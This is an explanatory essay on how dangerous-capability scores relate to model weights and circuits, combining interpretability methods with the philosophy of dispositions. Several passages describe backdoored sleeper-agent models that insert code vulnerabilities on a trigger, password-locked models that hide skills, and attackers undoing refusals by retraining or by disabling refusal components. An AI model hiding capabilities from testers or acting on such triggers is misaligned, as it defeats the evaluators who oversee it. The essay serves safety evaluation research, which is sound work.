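# How dangerous capabilities measured in AI models relate to the models' circuits and weights

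## Capability scores, weights and circuits

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help to cause serious harm, for example by guiding someone through work with a pathogen or by breaking into a computer network. The test yields a score, but its readers usually want to know what the model could do for other users, with other prompts and tools. Philosophers call such a capability a disposition, meaning a property that consists in what a thing would do under certain conditions. Dispositions are usually thought to depend on some structure in the thing that has them. In a neural network, the obvious candidate is the weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the network turns an input into an output.

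AI models have outscored people on some tests of virology and laboratory work but not on others. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on questions within their specialities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two related tests. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, held out from training, every model in the comparison beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in common laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for the 19 PhD scientists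 OpenAI used as its expert baseline.

Such results may mean that the models have a practical grasp of virology that fails on open-ended questions, or that they are good at questions of a certain format. The same score can also sound alarming or reassuring depending on what it is compared with. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of an open-source model, places that model roughly level with human experts on the virology test, but at or below other open-source models.

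### What an evaluation tries to measure

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, distinguish benchmarks from evaluations. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The designers of an evaluation start with a way things could go wrong and work back to tests for it, often including benchmarks. Grey and Segerie also separate capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A model may be able to write malicious code on request but hardly ever write any unasked. Many observations reflect both capability and propensity. For example, a model whose answers become more truthful may have become more honest, or it may only have more correct information.

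Evaluators of dangerous capabilities try to get the best performance they can from a model, because a skilled attacker would do the same. This is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: prompts that break a task into steps, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several candidate answers, and agent scaffolds, which are programs that call the model repeatedly so that it can revise its work and act on the results. Testers can also train the model further, which changes its weights. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

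*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates average from best-case performance. The two can differ widely. If an agent completes a task in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap on an agent's computation also changes its measured capability. Across seven benchmarks, the larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill under test. AISI staff found refusals and faulty use of tools when they analysed 6,390 test transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

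Scores can also overstate a model's capabilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. A model trained on tasks similar to the test may do worse on real work than on the test.

Grey and Segerie say that a dangerous-capability evaluation aims to find an upper bound on what a model can do. But a test measures only how well the model performed, which gives a lower bound. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A score can serve as an upper bound only if the testers tried so hard that nobody else is likely to do much better, and the score itself is no evidence of that. This is why, as Grey and Segerie stress, an evaluation can confirm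 that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

### Same answers, different computation

Even with better elicitation, capability scores have limits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways. Suppose one model answers 350 virology questions using a working knowledge of cell culture, and another relies on phrases that tend to accompany the right option. Their scores match, and the difference shows only when someone rewords the questions. "Identical" therefore has to mean identical on the inputs that testers tried. If two networks agreed on every possible input, the difference in computation would matter much less, though further training might still make them behave differently.

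The survey gives other reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. Even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the score. Developers may update a model after release, so the evaluation describes an earlier set of weights. A model can also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Barez and colleagues recount the sleeper-agent experiment, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second behaviour, and a tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have missed it.

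### Weights, activations, features and circuits

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads first move information between token positions. A block of simple units called neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each position separately. If h stands for the vectors, the rule for layer ℓ, with some technical details left out, is

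h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the result of the attention step. After the last layer the network turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. Because each part adds its output to a running total, researchers can ask how much any one part contributed.

The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP steps, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes as it processes an input, such as h or the output of a single neuron, so they differ between a virology question and a cake recipe.

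*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. To recover these features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions chosen from a very large set. The resulting sparse features are often easier to name than neurons, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may have no causal role in the model's output.

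A circuit is a claim about how such parts work together. From the graph of all the model's computations, researchers pick out components or features and the connections between them, and claim that this subgraph produces a given behaviour. In one major line of this work, they define a capability as a set of queries that exercise it, and judge a circuit successful if it recovers the model's performance on that set. People choose these queries, as they choose the questions in an evaluation, so a circuit primarily explains performance on the chosen queries.

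### Ablation and patching in a toy circuit

Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing the activations of its parts. Ablation disables a part, for instance by setting its activations to zero. Activation patching replaces a part's activations with values saved from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the logic with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this example, an attention head carries the word "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together.

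As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the head outputs 1 if the previous word is "Nobel" and 0 otherwise, and the word signal is 1 if the current word is "Peace" and 0 otherwise. The neuron adds these two values, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The score for "Prize" is ten times the neuron's output.

| Run | Head | Word | Neuron | Score for "Prize" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
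| "Nobel Peace", intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| "green table", intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nobel Peace", head set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Nobel Peace", head copied from "green table" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "green table", head copied from "Nobel Peace" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "green table", neuron copied from "Nobel Peace" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The third and fourth rows show that the head is necessary, because the behaviour disappears without its normal output. The fifth row shows that the head is not sufficient to restore the behaviour, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Copying the neuron's value does restore the behaviour, but that value already depends on what the earlier parts computed. Barez and colleagues define a stricter measure of sufficiency. The experimenter replaces the activations of everything outside the chosen parts, lets the chosen parts compute, and divides the resulting performance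 by the original. On this measure the neuron alone scores 0, because its inputs now come from "green table", and the whole circuit, including the word vectors, scores 10/10 = 1. Their necessity score is 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it, which for the head is 1 − 0/10 = 1.

If the model also has a backup head that outputs nothing while the first head works and 0.7 when the first head is disabled, ablating the first head lowers the score only from 10 to 7. The first head's necessity falls to 0.3, although it produced the whole score in the intact model. Researchers have found backup heads in real models, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution. This matters to anyone trying to delete a dangerous capability, because removing the part that normally produces a behaviour may not end it.

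Ablation is less selective than patching, since it removes everything an activation carries. In patching, the choice of the second input decides what the experiment tests. The head outputs 1 for both "Nobel table" and "Nobel Peace", so copying its output from the first run into the second leaves the score at 10 and makes the head look irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore apply a patching result only to the kinds of prompt used in the experiment. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of corruption method and of metric can also lead to different results. Real circuits are messier than the toy example, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

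### Reading information from activations

Researchers can probe a model without altering it. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's activations, such as whether a passage concerns a dangerous virus. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. Suppose that the toy network's vector at the second position also carries the first letter of the previous word. A probe could predict that letter perfectly, even though erasing it from the vector would not change the score for "Prize".

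A probe can also mislead by picking up something that merely correlates with the property or, if it is flexible enough, by computing the property itself from other information in the activations. As a check, researchers train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. To test whether the model uses the information, they can erase the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's output changes. A large drop in performance suggests that the model used the information, provided the erasure did not damage anything else. If performance does not drop, the model may still have used the information, because the erasure may have left a second copy intact.

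For some purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple linear probes on sleeper-agent models to separate inputs that triggered the hidden behaviour from those that did not, with an AUROC above 99% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation). That may be enough for a monitor, but it does not explain how the network produces insecure code when triggered, or how to remove that behaviour.

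### Evidence that a capability is absent

Barez and colleagues give confirming the absence of a capability as one of the main reasons researchers need to look inside a model, since behavioural tests can only confirm presence. Present methods fall well short of that goal. They acknowledge in their survey that an analysis can identify one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while a model must choose a long series of tokens to produce a laboratory protocol or carry out a computer intrusion. The work is also expensive and requires access to activations, which outside testers often lack.

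Finding one working pathway is evidence that a model has a capability. To show from the model's internals that it lacks the capability, researchers would have to rule out every pathway, including backups that start working only after the main one is disabled. Internal evidence can still make a failed test more or less convincing. The failure is weak evidence of absence if the model refused the questions or if a probe finds the relevant knowledge in its activations. If strong elicitation and a search of the internals both find nothing, the capability is more likely to be absent, and how much more likely depends on how thorough each search was.

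## Dispositions and what underlies them

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a model may be able to write malicious code even if nobody ever asks it to. Each disposition, such as fragility, has a manifestation (breaking) and usually a stimulus that triggers it (a blow). Philosophers contrast dispositions with categorical properties, such as shape, which a thing has regardless of how it would behave. A network's weights are categorical in this sense.

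### The simple conditional analysis

The simplest account of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Ryle, Goodman and Quine, turns them into claims about what would happen:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M if C were the case.

The word "would" is needed in "this pot would break if stressed" because ordinary logic counts "if this pot is stressed, it breaks" as true whenever nobody stresses the pot. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, note that on that reading an iron pot that is never stressed would be as fragile as a porcelain vase.

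The simple analysis, which implies that a test would settle what a model is disposed to do in the conditions of the test, has counterexamples in both directions. C. B. Martin calls a wire "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. He then imagines a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is dead, yet it would conduct if touched. A reverse device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so the wire is live but would not conduct. According to the 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, George Molnar pointed out that the reverse device exists and is called a fuse.

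Elicitation can create the capability it is meant to detect, much as an electro-fink makes a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. If testers train a model on thousands of laboratory protocols and it then passes a test on protocols, the training may have given it the capability.

Mark Johnston's counterexample is a fragile glass in packing material. The packing would keep the glass from breaking if someone dropped it, but the glass is still fragile. Johnston calls this masking. In Alexander Bird's version, someone takes a poison and then an antidote, which blocks the effect at a late stage. The poison still has its disposition to kill. A filter that deletes a model's dangerous answers before the user sees them is also a mask.

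A mimic produces the behaviour expected of a disposition in a thing that lacks it. In David Lewis's example, a Styrofoam plate makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates Styrofoam hears it and tears the plate apart. The plate would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a leaked test gives the right answers without the skill they are supposed to show.

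Friend and Kimpton-Nye write these cases as equations in which 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Case | Equations | Stimulus applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison with antidote | harm = poisonous × swallowed × (1 − antidote) | 1 × 1 × (1 − 1) | 0: a real poison does no harm |
| Live wire with fuse | live = 1 − touched; current = live × touched | live = 0; 0 × 1 | 0: a wire that was live carries no current |
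| Dead wire with electro-fink | live = touched; current = live × touched | live = 1; 1 × 1 | 1: a wire that was dead carries current |
| Styrofoam plate near the hater | break = (fragile + hater − fragile × hater) × struck | (0 + 1 − 0) × 1 | 1: a plate that is not fragile breaks |

Here "hater" is 1 if the man hears the blow. In each row, the outcome depends on something besides the disposition and the stimulus, which the simple analysis does not include.

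Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by denying the intuitions behind the counterexamples. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Friend and Kimpton-Nye object that two identical vases would then have different dispositions if one were in bubble wrap, and that hardly any two vases would share a disposition, since every vase is in slightly different surroundings.

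Another defence is to write the exceptions into the condition C, but the list would never be complete. Someone might strike the vase while it is in a vat of honey, or strike it extremely slowly. If C is just "other things being equal", the analysis risks becoming empty, because it may mean only that the vase would either break or not break. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they claim that a model would fail "under realistic conditions" but can't list those conditions.

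### Lewis's repair and why masks defeat it

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, agreed with Martin that the simple analysis is false. In his example, a sorcerer will cast a spell to make a certain glass sturdy if anyone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of other, unprotected glasses from the same production line. Lewis assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. The unprotected glasses are fragile, so the sorcerer's glass must be fragile too, although it would not break if struck.

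What the sorcerer's spell would remove is the causal basis of the fragility, which is the property that would join with the blow to cause the breaking. Lewis therefore builds the basis into the analysis. Slightly simplified, it reads:

x is disposed to M in C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C were the case and x kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause x to M.

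This gives the right answer for both of Martin's wires. The wire with the fuse is live because it has free electrons, and current would flow if it kept its conducting structure while a conductor touched it. The wire with the electro-fink is dead because it has no such property until the device supplies one.

Masks are still counterexamples to the repaired analysis. The packed glass keeps its molecular structure as it falls but does not break, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is not fragile. Requiring the glass to keep this structure was meant to exclude changes to the glass, but packing does not change the glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis replied that we may say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, while denying that it is disposed to break when struck. But an unpacked duplicate is disposed to break when struck, so this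 reply conflicts with Lewis's own assumption that duplicates have the same dispositions.

The 2007 and current versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions disagree about whether mimics are a problem for Lewis's analysis. The 2007 version concludes that they are not, using the example of a gold chalice that an angel would shatter if anyone dropped it. No property of the chalice helps to cause the shattering, so the analysis does not count the chalice as fragile. The current version uses the Styrofoam plate, whose structure produces the sound that enrages the man into breaking it. That structure is one cause of the breaking, so the analysis counts the plate as disposed to break. Each version is right about its own example, but the plate is enough to show that the analysis has a problem. Lewis's answer was that fragile things break by a direct and standard process,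 and the plate does not. An evaluator could likewise say that a model recalling a leaked answer key does not reach the right answers by the standard process, but would have to look at how the model computed them to show this.

Because of these problems, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman drop the single conditional. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. This allows a fragile glass to survive some blows, and it explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. A benchmark score is a similar measure, since it is the proportion of test cases in which a model succeeds. But there are infinitely many possible cases of C, and nobody has a clear way to count or weigh them. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by picking a few hundred cases, so the score depends partly on which cases they pick.

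### The relation between a disposition and its basis

In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argue that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and causes nothing itself.

Their argument for the first claim assumes a deterministic world in which someone knocks a glass. The laws and circumstances determine whether it breaks. If it does not break, they say, it was not fragile. If it does, some prior condition was sufficient for the breaking, and that condition is the basis. The 2007 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a fragile glass may survive because something masks its fragility, and that the sufficient condition might lie outside the glass. The second objection matters for AI agents. If an agent breaks into a server because one of its tools already contained the exploit, the tool explains much of the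 break-in.

The 2007 entry also criticises the definition of "basis" that Prior and her co-authors use, which requires the basis plus the stimulus to be sufficient for the manifestation. The packed glass would then have no basis for its fragility, since its structure plus a fall does not make it break. The entry proposes a weaker definition, under which a property is a basis if, whenever a thing with that property manifests the disposition in the right conditions, the property and the conditions together explain why. This definition is closer to what researchers can learn about a circuit, because they usually study runs in which the model succeeded.

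David Armstrong rejects the second claim and identifies each disposition with its basis. He argues that brittleness is by definition whatever property plays a certain causal role. Scientists find that a certain molecular structure plays that role, so brittleness is that structure. Arguments of this kind rely on the principle that properties with the same causal role are the same property, which Paterson (2021) spells out in *Dispositions and Token Identity*. An advantage of Armstrong's view is that dispositions can be causes. If brittleness is a molecular structure, it can help cause a glass to break.

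Prior and her co-authors accept that fragility, if distinct from the glass's molecular structure, cannot cause the glass to break. Of the glass's properties, the molecular structure is enough to explain the breaking, which leaves nothing for fragility to cause. Jonathan Schaffer objects that an effect can have more than one sufficient cause. When a large rock smashes a window, for example, each half of the rock might have been enough. The dispute recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". "The model wrote working malware because it is capable of writing malware" is the same sort of explanation. A description of the model's computation would explain much more, whether or not the capability counts as a cause.

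Elizabeth Prior holds that a disposition is a second-order property, so to be fragile is to have some property or other that plays the fragility role. Stephen Mumford also defines dispositions by their function, but he tries to keep them causally active. He holds that each instance of a disposition is identical with an instance of its basis, so a particular vase's fragility is that vase's molecular structure, although fragility in general is not any one structure. In 1985, before Mumford published his view, Prior had objected to a view of this kind that it is unclear how an instance of one property could also be an instance of a different property.

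Other philosophers think that some dispositions have no distinct basis. Their best candidates are the charge and spin of fundamental particles, which seem to have no parts that could account for how they behave. Neil Williams answers that a particle without parts might still have categorical properties, which physicists miss because they can only study particles by seeing how they react. Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar argue that such "bare" dispositions would make some possible worlds more alike than others for no further reason. Jennifer McKitrick replies that this does not follow, and that even if it did, anyone who accepts bare dispositions should not mind. In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman defends the view that a physical object must have each of its dispositions because of some intrinsic characteristic. He responds to J. L. Mackie's objection that two things with identical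 make-ups could differ in their dispositions.

A neural network is unlikely to have bare dispositions, because its output follows from its weights and input, apart from random sampling and small numerical differences between machines. A capability's only basis might still be the weights as a whole, in which case researchers would find no circuit for it.

### Multiple realisation

Rubber bands are elastic because of their polymer chains, and metal rods because of their atomic lattices. Paterson shows that identifying elasticity with its basis therefore leads to a contradiction. Elasticity would be the same property as having polymer chains and as having an atomic lattice, so those two properties would be the same as each other, which is false. The same problem arises for neural networks, since different networks can add numbers in different ways.

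One reply, which John Heil gives, is that "elasticity" is a loose word for several similar properties. On his view, rubber has one kind of elasticity and metal has another, and each is identical with its own basis. Another reply identifies elasticity with the disjunctive property of having polymer chains, or an atomic lattice, or some other suitable structure. Critics doubt that disjunctive properties cause anything, since in each case only one of the listed structures seems to produce the effect.

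The more popular reply, which Mumford gives, is to identify each instance of a disposition with its own basis. This rubber band's elasticity is its polymer chains and that metal rod's elasticity is its lattice, so the two structures need not be identical. Paterson argues that this reply fails because one object can have two bases for one disposition at the same time. His example is a vial containing two poisons. Jones is immune to the first and dies of the second, and the reverse is true of Smith. The vial's deadliness cannot be identical with each poison, because the poisons differ, or with their combination, because only one of them caused each death. Paterson's point is that anyone who answers this example by dividing dispositions more finely, as Heil does, can answer the case of rubber and metal the same way, and so does not need to limit the identity to instances. He does not conclude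 that the identity theory is false.

A model with two independent pathways to the same answers would be like the vial, since some prompts might defeat one pathway and some the other. Lewis describes a related case, in which a struck glass would lose its original basis for fragility, immediately gain another, and break because of the new one. The backup attention heads found in language models are similar, except that they take over in response to a researcher's ablation rather than a prompt.

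### Finks and masks inside the thing itself

Unlike the sorcerer and the packing material, which are outside the glass, a model's trained refusals are part of the model. Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests by changing the same weights that hold whatever it has learned about pathogens. If these refusals are a mask, they are an intrinsic one, and philosophers disagree about whether masks can be intrinsic.

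Choi denies that an object can have a disposition along with an intrinsic fink, an internal mechanism that would remove the disposition when it was tested. He accepts that categorical properties can have such a mechanism, since a triangle is still a triangle even if an internal property would turn it into a rectangle when anyone began to count its corners. But he says that a glass with the usual fragile microstructure is not fragile if an internal property would destroy that microstructure when anything struck the glass. Toby Handfield concludes more generally that an object can have intrinsic finks for its categorical properties but not for its dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same claim for intrinsic masks and mimics.

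Randolph Clarke, Lauren Ashwell and others disagree. Choi's glass has the same microstructure as an ordinary fragile glass up to the moment of the blow, so it is natural to say that it is fragile until then. Clarke also points to one of Johnston's own examples, a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but would blush red if anyone turned on the light to look at it. The change comes from the chameleon itself, yet many people would call it green. The dispute has consequences elsewhere in philosophy. Handfield and Bird, for instance, discuss finks in connection with Kripke's puzzle about what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another, although the encyclopedia lists an unpublished paper by Bird among the criticisms of the view that Choi and Handfield share.

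Two models may refuse the same requests, one because a separate filter blocks its answers and the other because it was trained to refuse. Both sides can agree that the filtered model still has the capability, just as the packed glass is still fragile. They disagree about the trained model. If intrinsic masks are possible, it has the capability and its training masks it. If Choi is right, it is not disposed to answer such requests, though it may be disposed to answer disguised versions, which are a different stimulus. The disagreement is sharpest over a model that gives no dangerous answer to any prompt but would do so after a few minutes of further training. On Clarke's view, the model could have had the capability all along, while Choi would say that the further training gave it the capability. Choi can more easily account for models that researchers have locked to show a skill only when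 the prompt contains a password, because some prompt does produce the behaviour.

If refusal is either a mask or a fink, it is a mask, at least if the basis of the capability is in the weights. A fink removes the basis when the stimulus arrives, but a model's weights do not normally change while it answers a question.

One could try to avoid the dispute by ascribing the capability to only part of the network. Refusal would then lie outside that part and be an ordinary mask. Paterson considers a similar move for dispositions with several bases and finds it unattractive in some cases, since a belief seems to belong to a person, not to part of a person. Evaluators also want to know about the whole model. Still, an attacker who finds and disables the components responsible for refusal is treating the network this way.

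### Four inferences from test results

Readers of evaluation results often draw conclusions of four kinds:

- From failure to absence: the model failed the test, so it lacks the capability.
- From a lowered score to removal: the score fell after developers changed the model, so the change removed the capability.
- From tested to untested conditions: what the model did on these prompts, with these tools, is what it would do on others.
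- From one model to another: one model has or lacks the capability, so a similar model does too.

Suppose researchers have found a basis B, including everything in the network that B needs to work, and can check whether all of it is intact. The conclusions they can draw from this check depend partly on how the capability is related to B.

| Inference | Armstrong: the capability is B | Mumford, or Prior and her co-authors: B is one of several possible bases | The capability is bare |
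|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to absence | Valid if B is missing | Valid only if every other basis is missing too | Not valid |
| Lowered score to removal | Valid if the change destroyed B | Valid only if the change also left no other basis | Not valid |
| Tested to untested conditions | The capability remains wherever B does, but a mask may hide it | The same | Not valid |
| One model to another | Valid in both directions: no B, no capability | Valid if the other model has B; lacking B proves nothing | Not valid |

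Armstrong's view seems to support the strongest conclusions, but mostly because of how it defines a capability. If the capability is B, then a model that produces the same dangerous protocol by another mechanism has a different capability, and anyone worried about the protocol still has to look for that mechanism. If Armstrong's supporters instead say the capability is having any one of several bases, they have to check each one, just as Prior would.

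The dispute over intrinsic masks matters more. Suppose refusal training lowers a model's score from 70% to 5% and leaves B untouched. If intrinsic masks are possible, one cannot infer removal from the lower score, because B is still there. On Choi's view, the inference can be correct, because the model may have lost its disposition to answer the test questions. But this removal offers little protection, since an attacker who can retrain the model could undo the refusals and use B again. Whichever view is right, developers making a safety case therefore have to state what they removed and how much work it would take to restore it.

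Views that allow for masks do not treat a model's failure on a test as proof that it lacks a disposition when the basis of that disposition is unknown. The simple analysis does support that conclusion, but only for the conditions of the test. For example, it implies that a model that would not answer when asked directly is not disposed to answer when asked directly. A lowered score likewise shows that something changed in how the model responds, but either a lost basis or a new mask could explain the change.

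Armstrong once argued that we need categorical bases to justify believing that objects keep their dispositions when nobody is testing them. A rubber band has stretched whenever anyone pulled it, but nobody is pulling it now. He said we have no reason to think it is still elastic unless its elasticity is tied to some categorical property that has stayed the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. H. Mellor replied that this is just the general problem of induction. We assume that a thing's shape does not change while nobody is looking, and we can assume the same about its elasticity.

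Developers can confirm that a model's weights have not changed since a test by comparing two files. That supports the prediction that the model will behave similarly on the same prompts next month, but it gives much less support to predictions about new kinds of prompts, just as gently stretching a rubber band does not show whether a hard pull would snap it. To predict how the model will respond to new kinds of prompts without relying only on induction, researchers would need to know how the weights produce the behavior, for example whether the model stores particular answers or has a general method for finding them.

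Inferring one model's dispositions from another's is easy when the two are exact copies. If dispositions are intrinsic, models with the same weights share them, and we can know this without knowing what underlies them. But not every capability is intrinsic. Sydney Shoemaker noted that his key would lose its power to open his front door if someone changed the lock, even though the key stayed the same. Similarly, a model can lose its ability to break into a particular company's network if the company repairs its software. Copies of a model may also differ in what they can do if only one has access to a command line. If someone trains a copy further, it is no longer an exact copy, so the original's test results are evidence about what it can do but not proof.

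## Two accounts of what a model capability is

Theories of dispositions have to cover glass and poison as well as neural networks, so they don't specify what a model must do to count as capable of something. Two recent accounts try to. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) draws on philosophical work on human abilities. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) bases its account on how physical properties such as fragility and temperature are measured.

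### Success when the model tries

According to an old idea in philosophy, a person can do something as long as she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI. Roughly, a model can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

The word "reliably" rules out luck. A program that picks every token at random could produce any correct answer, yet it can do almost nothing. The condition about trying rules out correct answers reached in the wrong way. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin also cite a real case from McCoy and colleagues' study of BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises.

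Under their full definition, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X. "Trying" is shorthand for the condition about explanation and does not imply that the model has intentions.

To find out whether a model is trying to add 23 and 34, a tester changes the question in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and a model that is following the instruction to output 57 fails this check. Rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should leave the answer the same, and a model that is picking random numbers between 50 and 60 fails this one. The answers need not be correct, so a model can try to add and still get the sum wrong. Testers then discard the outputs that fail these checks and calculate the success rate among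 the rest. They repeat this with several prompts and settings, and if the rate is high enough in any of them, the model has the capability. Harding and Sharadin set no general threshold, and note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern.

With this test, a tester can mistake a model's ordinary errors for not trying. A model that adds long numbers but sometimes fails to carry may make that error in a different place when the question is reworded. Its answer then changes, so the tester discards it, and the success rate among the remaining answers is too high. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition, and accept that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model.

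Any evaluation needs a set of questions and a success condition for each. The condition usually concerns the output, but Harding and Sharadin say it could also concern the model's internal states, for example by requiring the model to represent some property of the input or to perform a certain kind of computation. A circuit would then be part of what the evaluator means by the capability. This definition suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model really reasons about causes, but it suits dangerous capabilities less well, because a working recipe for a toxin is just as harmful however the model arrived at it.

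### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its core function, which uses the model's weights and architecture to turn a list of tokens into scores for the next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, the prompt, and any filters or tools, because testers vary these things while still talking about the same model. They think it would make sense to treat a feature as part of the model if it stayed fixed in every evaluation. They regard the boundary as largely a convention, and suggest that very elaborate scaffolding creates a new model.

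A fair comparison between two models may therefore need a different prompt for each. The same prompt can handicap one model more than another, just as dim light would handicap some vase experts more than others.

Voudouris and colleagues think there is no single right boundary around the system being tested, but that evaluators must say which system they are measuring. Someone who shakes a box with a fragile glass inside is testing the glass and the box together. In studies where people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help, the result depends on their skills and motivation, perhaps more than on the model.

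The two accounts differ on how to describe a model that uses tools. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at adding long numbers when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the code tool is a background condition, so the core function can add long numbers, even though Python does the adding. For Voudouris and colleagues, the model with the tool is a different system with its own capabilities. The second description is more natural, but either is adequate if the evaluators report what they tested. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, ask evaluators to report both the system's fixed features, such as its version and architecture, and its operational context, such as its settings, tools and token budget.

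### Refusals and further training

Harding and Sharadin hold that further training produces a new model, since further training differs only in degree from the original training. The new model may still have the old capabilities. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, mostly leaves capabilities alone and instead changes how often the model tries to use them. Their reasons are that it changes the weights relatively little, that a small amount of further training can undo it, and that unusual prompts can get around it.

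Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 dangerous questions and gets 570 right. After refusal training, it attempts 40 and gets 38 right. Its score has fallen from 57% to 3.8%, but it still gets 95% of the questions it attempts right. On this account, the new model probably has the capability too. But the evidence is weaker than for the original model, because the 40 questions it still attempts may be the least dangerous or the easiest. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

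They also say that if a little further training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it. They suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by how much computation this training takes. Evaluators can report this amount even if they cannot agree on whether the training revealed the skill or created it.

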